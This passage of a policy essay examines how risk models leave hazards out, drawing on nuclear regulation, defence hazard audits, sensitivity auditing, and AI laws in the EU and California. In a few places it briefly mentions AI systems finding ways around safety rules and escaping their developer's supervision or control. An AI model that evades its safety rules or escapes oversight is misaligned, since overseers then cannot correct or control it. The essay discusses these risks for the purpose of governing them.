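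A regulator may find it hard to tell a thorough hazard analysis from a poor one. NRC staff told Thomas and colleagues that the results depend on the team's competence, and that the agency lacked specific enough criteria for judging either the analysis or the team.

### Rules for leaving things out

The NRC also has detailed guidance on what a plant owner may leave out of a risk model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides completeness uncertainty into gaps the analysts know about and gaps they don't. For a known gap, the owner can extend the model, show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision, or change the request so that the gap no longer matters.

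The guidance includes a standard list of hazards to consider, from tsunamis and river floods to falling satellites. An owner must give a reason for leaving one out, and several of the rules would disallow reasons that analysts gave in earlier cases.

| Rule in the NRC guidance | Kind of omission it guards against |
|---|---|
| Analysts can't drop a hazard just because the plant meets its original design requirements | A tsunami crossed off because of the wave height the designers assumed |
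| They can't assume in advance that operators will recover from a fault | A failure that looks minor because a pilot should react within seconds |
| They must consider whether one cause could disable similar components | A flood that disables every backup generator |
| All dropped accident sequences together should contribute less than 5% of the hazard's total | Hundreds of pathways dropped because each one is small |

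The 5% limit also stops analysts from dropping a pathway by splitting it into small sequences. Suppose each sequence they drop must contribute less than 1% of the total. They could divide a pathway that contributes 8% into ten sequences of 0.8% each, and every one would pass. But the ten together would exceed the 5% limit, so the analysts would have to use a stricter test for each sequence.

Analysts often have to overestimate a risk before they can leave it out of a model. The guidance calls this a bounding analysis, in which they assume the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency. Uncertainty about a hazard is then a reason to keep it in the model, whereas TEPCO treated uncertainty about the tsunami as a reason to wait. But an outcome is credible if relevant experts could believe it, so an owner can still benefit from influencing which experts are considered relevant.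 In Japan, the power companies had helped to choose the standard method for estimating tsunami heights.

The 5% limit is also weak because it depends on the calculated total. If that total is 2 in 100,000 a year, analysts can drop sequences contributing up to 1 in a million. If pessimistic assumptions about the listed sequences raise it to 10 in 100,000, they can drop five times as much. The same assumptions that make a model look more cautious could therefore let its owner leave more out.

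Changing the request can be a good solution. A plant with no model of fires can limit a proposed change to equipment that plays no part in fighting or surviving a fire, so the risk from fire stays the same. But the reviewer then has to check that the equipment is unrelated to fire risk, which is difficult without a model of fires.

The rules don't cover hazards nobody has thought of, which the guidance leaves to safety margins and similar measures. They also allow gaps where experts disagree about the right method. Risk models usually omit the effects of ageing equipment and of how a company is organised, so an owner's risk model may not include the commercial pressure that makes the owner careless about maintenance. The standard list also omits sabotage, the initiating event that NRC staff left out of their analysis of fuel pools.

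### Scenarios chosen by a regulator

A company can't leave out a scenario that a regulator requires it to analyse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares how five industries divide this work. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, the French non-profit that scored AI companies' safety frameworks.

| Industry | Set from outside | Left to the company or operator |
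|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Severe accidents that every design must withstand, such as a major break in a coolant pipe | A wider model covering thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | Tests such as climbing safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | A search for other hazards, under international standards |
| Banking | Stress tests based on a severe recession or market fall | Models of the bank's own losses |
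| US Navy submarines | Requirements for a watertight hull and recovery from flooding | Evidence of compliance, which Navy officials check |
| Cybersecurity | Shared schemes for classifying threats | Models of attacks on the company's own systems |

Touzet and colleagues found that every industry mixes fixed requirements with estimates of probability. A requirement based on a fixed scenario gives an interested party less to adjust, because the system either passes or fails regardless of how likely the accident is. The US Navy goes furthest, refusing to certify a submarine on the basis of probability estimates because nobody can verify them. It also separates responsibility for design, materials and construction so that each can be checked independently.

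But a fixed list can also be wrong. The fixed scenarios used for nuclear power were poor at predicting an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, and in Japan the regulator itself ruled out a long blackout. Companies also have a reason to lobby a regulator that chooses the scenarios, as Japan's plant operators did.

A fixed list would be even harder to draw up for AI. A reactor has one main job and a known design, whereas people use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks and its developers can't fully explain how it works. Touzet and colleagues add that AI systems can find ways around safety rules. They suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This arrangement would help only if the auditors could add scenarios to a developer's model as well as check its calculations.

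### Rival teams and independent lists

When two teams separately list the hazards of the same system, each list shows what the other team missed. The UK Ministry of Defence had a chance to try this when two companies competed to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Independent auditors compared the companies' lists halfway through the competition and again at the end (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006, *Measuring Hazard Identification*).

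They also estimated how many hazards both companies had missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist tags the first catch, releases it, and checks what share of a second catch is tagged. For hazards, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of hazards on both.

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | On both lists | Found by either | Estimated total |
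|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

Halfway through, each company had found only about half to two-thirds of the estimated total number of hazards. One had missed excessive vibration, and the other inadequate ventilation. By the end, each had found more than 85%, and the ministry told the winner about some hazards it might have left out. Different auditors made the two comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from how they matched the descriptions. The companies had also designed different equipment, which explains some of the gaps.

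The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 hazards. Both teams find the 60 obvious ones, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 40. Each team lists about 64 hazards and the lists share about 60, so the estimated total is only 68. A hazard that both teams prefer not to mention has the same effect as one that is hard to find. The two companies at the defence ministry wanted the same contract, so they had similar reasons to leave out a hazard that would make the equipment look too dangerous to buy.

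Teams with opposite interests would therefore be a better choice. Oxnard had such teams by accident, because the gas company and the city each hired consultants. Comparing the teams' lists of hazards would also take much less work than settling their arguments over probabilities. Caseley and colleagues found that the auditors could match most hazards quickly, but had more trouble when one company's "human error" corresponded to three separate hazards on the other's list.

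A regulator that can't pay for a second full analysis could ask reviewers to list pathways themselves before they see the developer's list. The best reason to do this is that people who saw the pruned fault trees noticed so little of what was missing. If a reviewer of a report like Anthropic's listed ten pathways without seeing the company's eight, and five matched, the two lists would contain 13 different pathways and the estimated total would be 16. An estimate from such small numbers would be very rough, but the five pathways that only the reviewer listed would be useful whatever the total.

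The developer could still limit this check by deciding what the reviewers know. A reviewer who hasn't heard that thousands of contractors use an AI model without its usual filters is unlikely to list that as a pathway. Before they write their lists, reviewers need to know how the developer uses its systems, but they shouldn't see its conclusions about the risk.

### Questions about framing and interests

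In 2013 Andrea Saltelli, who studies mathematical modelling, and his colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, a broader check than ordinary sensitivity analysis. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions and asks whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty for their own benefit. The auditor also asks who framed the problem, who gains from that framing, and whether the model answers the right question.

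In 2017 Araujo, Saltelli and Schnepf applied these questions to PISA, the international school tests run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Supporters of the tests had used the scores to predict how much economic growth would increase if schooling improved. The three researchers questioned this use of the scores and also looked at which pupils the tests left out. Checking only the arithmetic would have missed both points, just as it would have missed that the NRC's safety goals for fuel pools ignore displacement.

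Sensitivity auditing depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, and two auditors may disagree about what the right question is. A company could also audit itself and publish answers to every question without changing the model. The method works best when the auditor can run the model with a different scope, as the NRC's critics could with its published results.

### Legal duties for AI developers

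The European Union and California have both specified parts of an AI risk model's scope in writing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced AI models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four risks that the chapter names: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

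Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess all four risks and look for other large-scale ones. They must also write scenarios for each risk and model how it could cause harm. These requirements matter most for risks that companies had chosen not to track. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared, but because it signed the Code, it still has to assess harmful manipulation.

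The company still decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, as long as they are "appropriate". It could cover loss of control with one unlikely story and leave out the more ordinary ways an AI might escape supervision. The Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but mainly to test the AI model, not to write the scenarios. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines, from August 2, 2026.

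California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and it forbids false or misleading statements about that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of behaviour:

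- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

Each part of this definition sets a limit like those in older risk models. If an AI contributed to ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people, none would be large enough to count, although together they killed 400. Manipulation that slowly damaged an election wouldn't count either. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which builds a marginal-risk baseline into the definition.

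A clear definition stops companies from choosing a narrower one for their legal reports, but companies can lobby the legislators who have to agree on it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of AI developers. Several AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 doesn't require these audits, so nobody independent has to check whether a developer's list of pathways is complete.

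### What the checks cost

All these checks tend to make risk models longer. STPA produced many scenarios even for Loviisa's fairly simple cooling system, and a regulator with limited time may overlook the serious ones. Pessimistic estimates of minor hazards can cause a similar problem. Drouin and colleagues warn that such estimates exaggerate some risks and can hide the ones that matter most.

A thorough procedure can also make people too confident. Heikkilä and colleagues report that the STPA handbook describes its four types of unsafe command as a complete list in every case. Even a complete set of questions can't guarantee that a team will think of every answer. Leveson writes that companies often check safety late in a project, when changes are expensive, and so aim to show that the design is safe. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan found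 this fault. Checking safety before the design is final makes it cheaper to act on an unwelcome result.

Reviewers often need the cooperation of the people they review. The defence ministry, as the customer, negotiated the auditors' access to the companies' documents, so the companies had less control over the reviews than AI developers have over METR's. Even the NRC worked with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, on its guidance about uncertainty. EPRI's engineers understood the plants, but they also worked for an industry that would save money if the guidance allowed more omissions.

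Reviewers can also have interests of their own. People who teach a hazard-search method benefit when it finds hazards that others missed, and a campaign group may get more attention for a long list of dangers than for a short one. Regulators can ask reviewers for some reason to think that an added pathway is large, which is the standard Lewis's group used for reactors.
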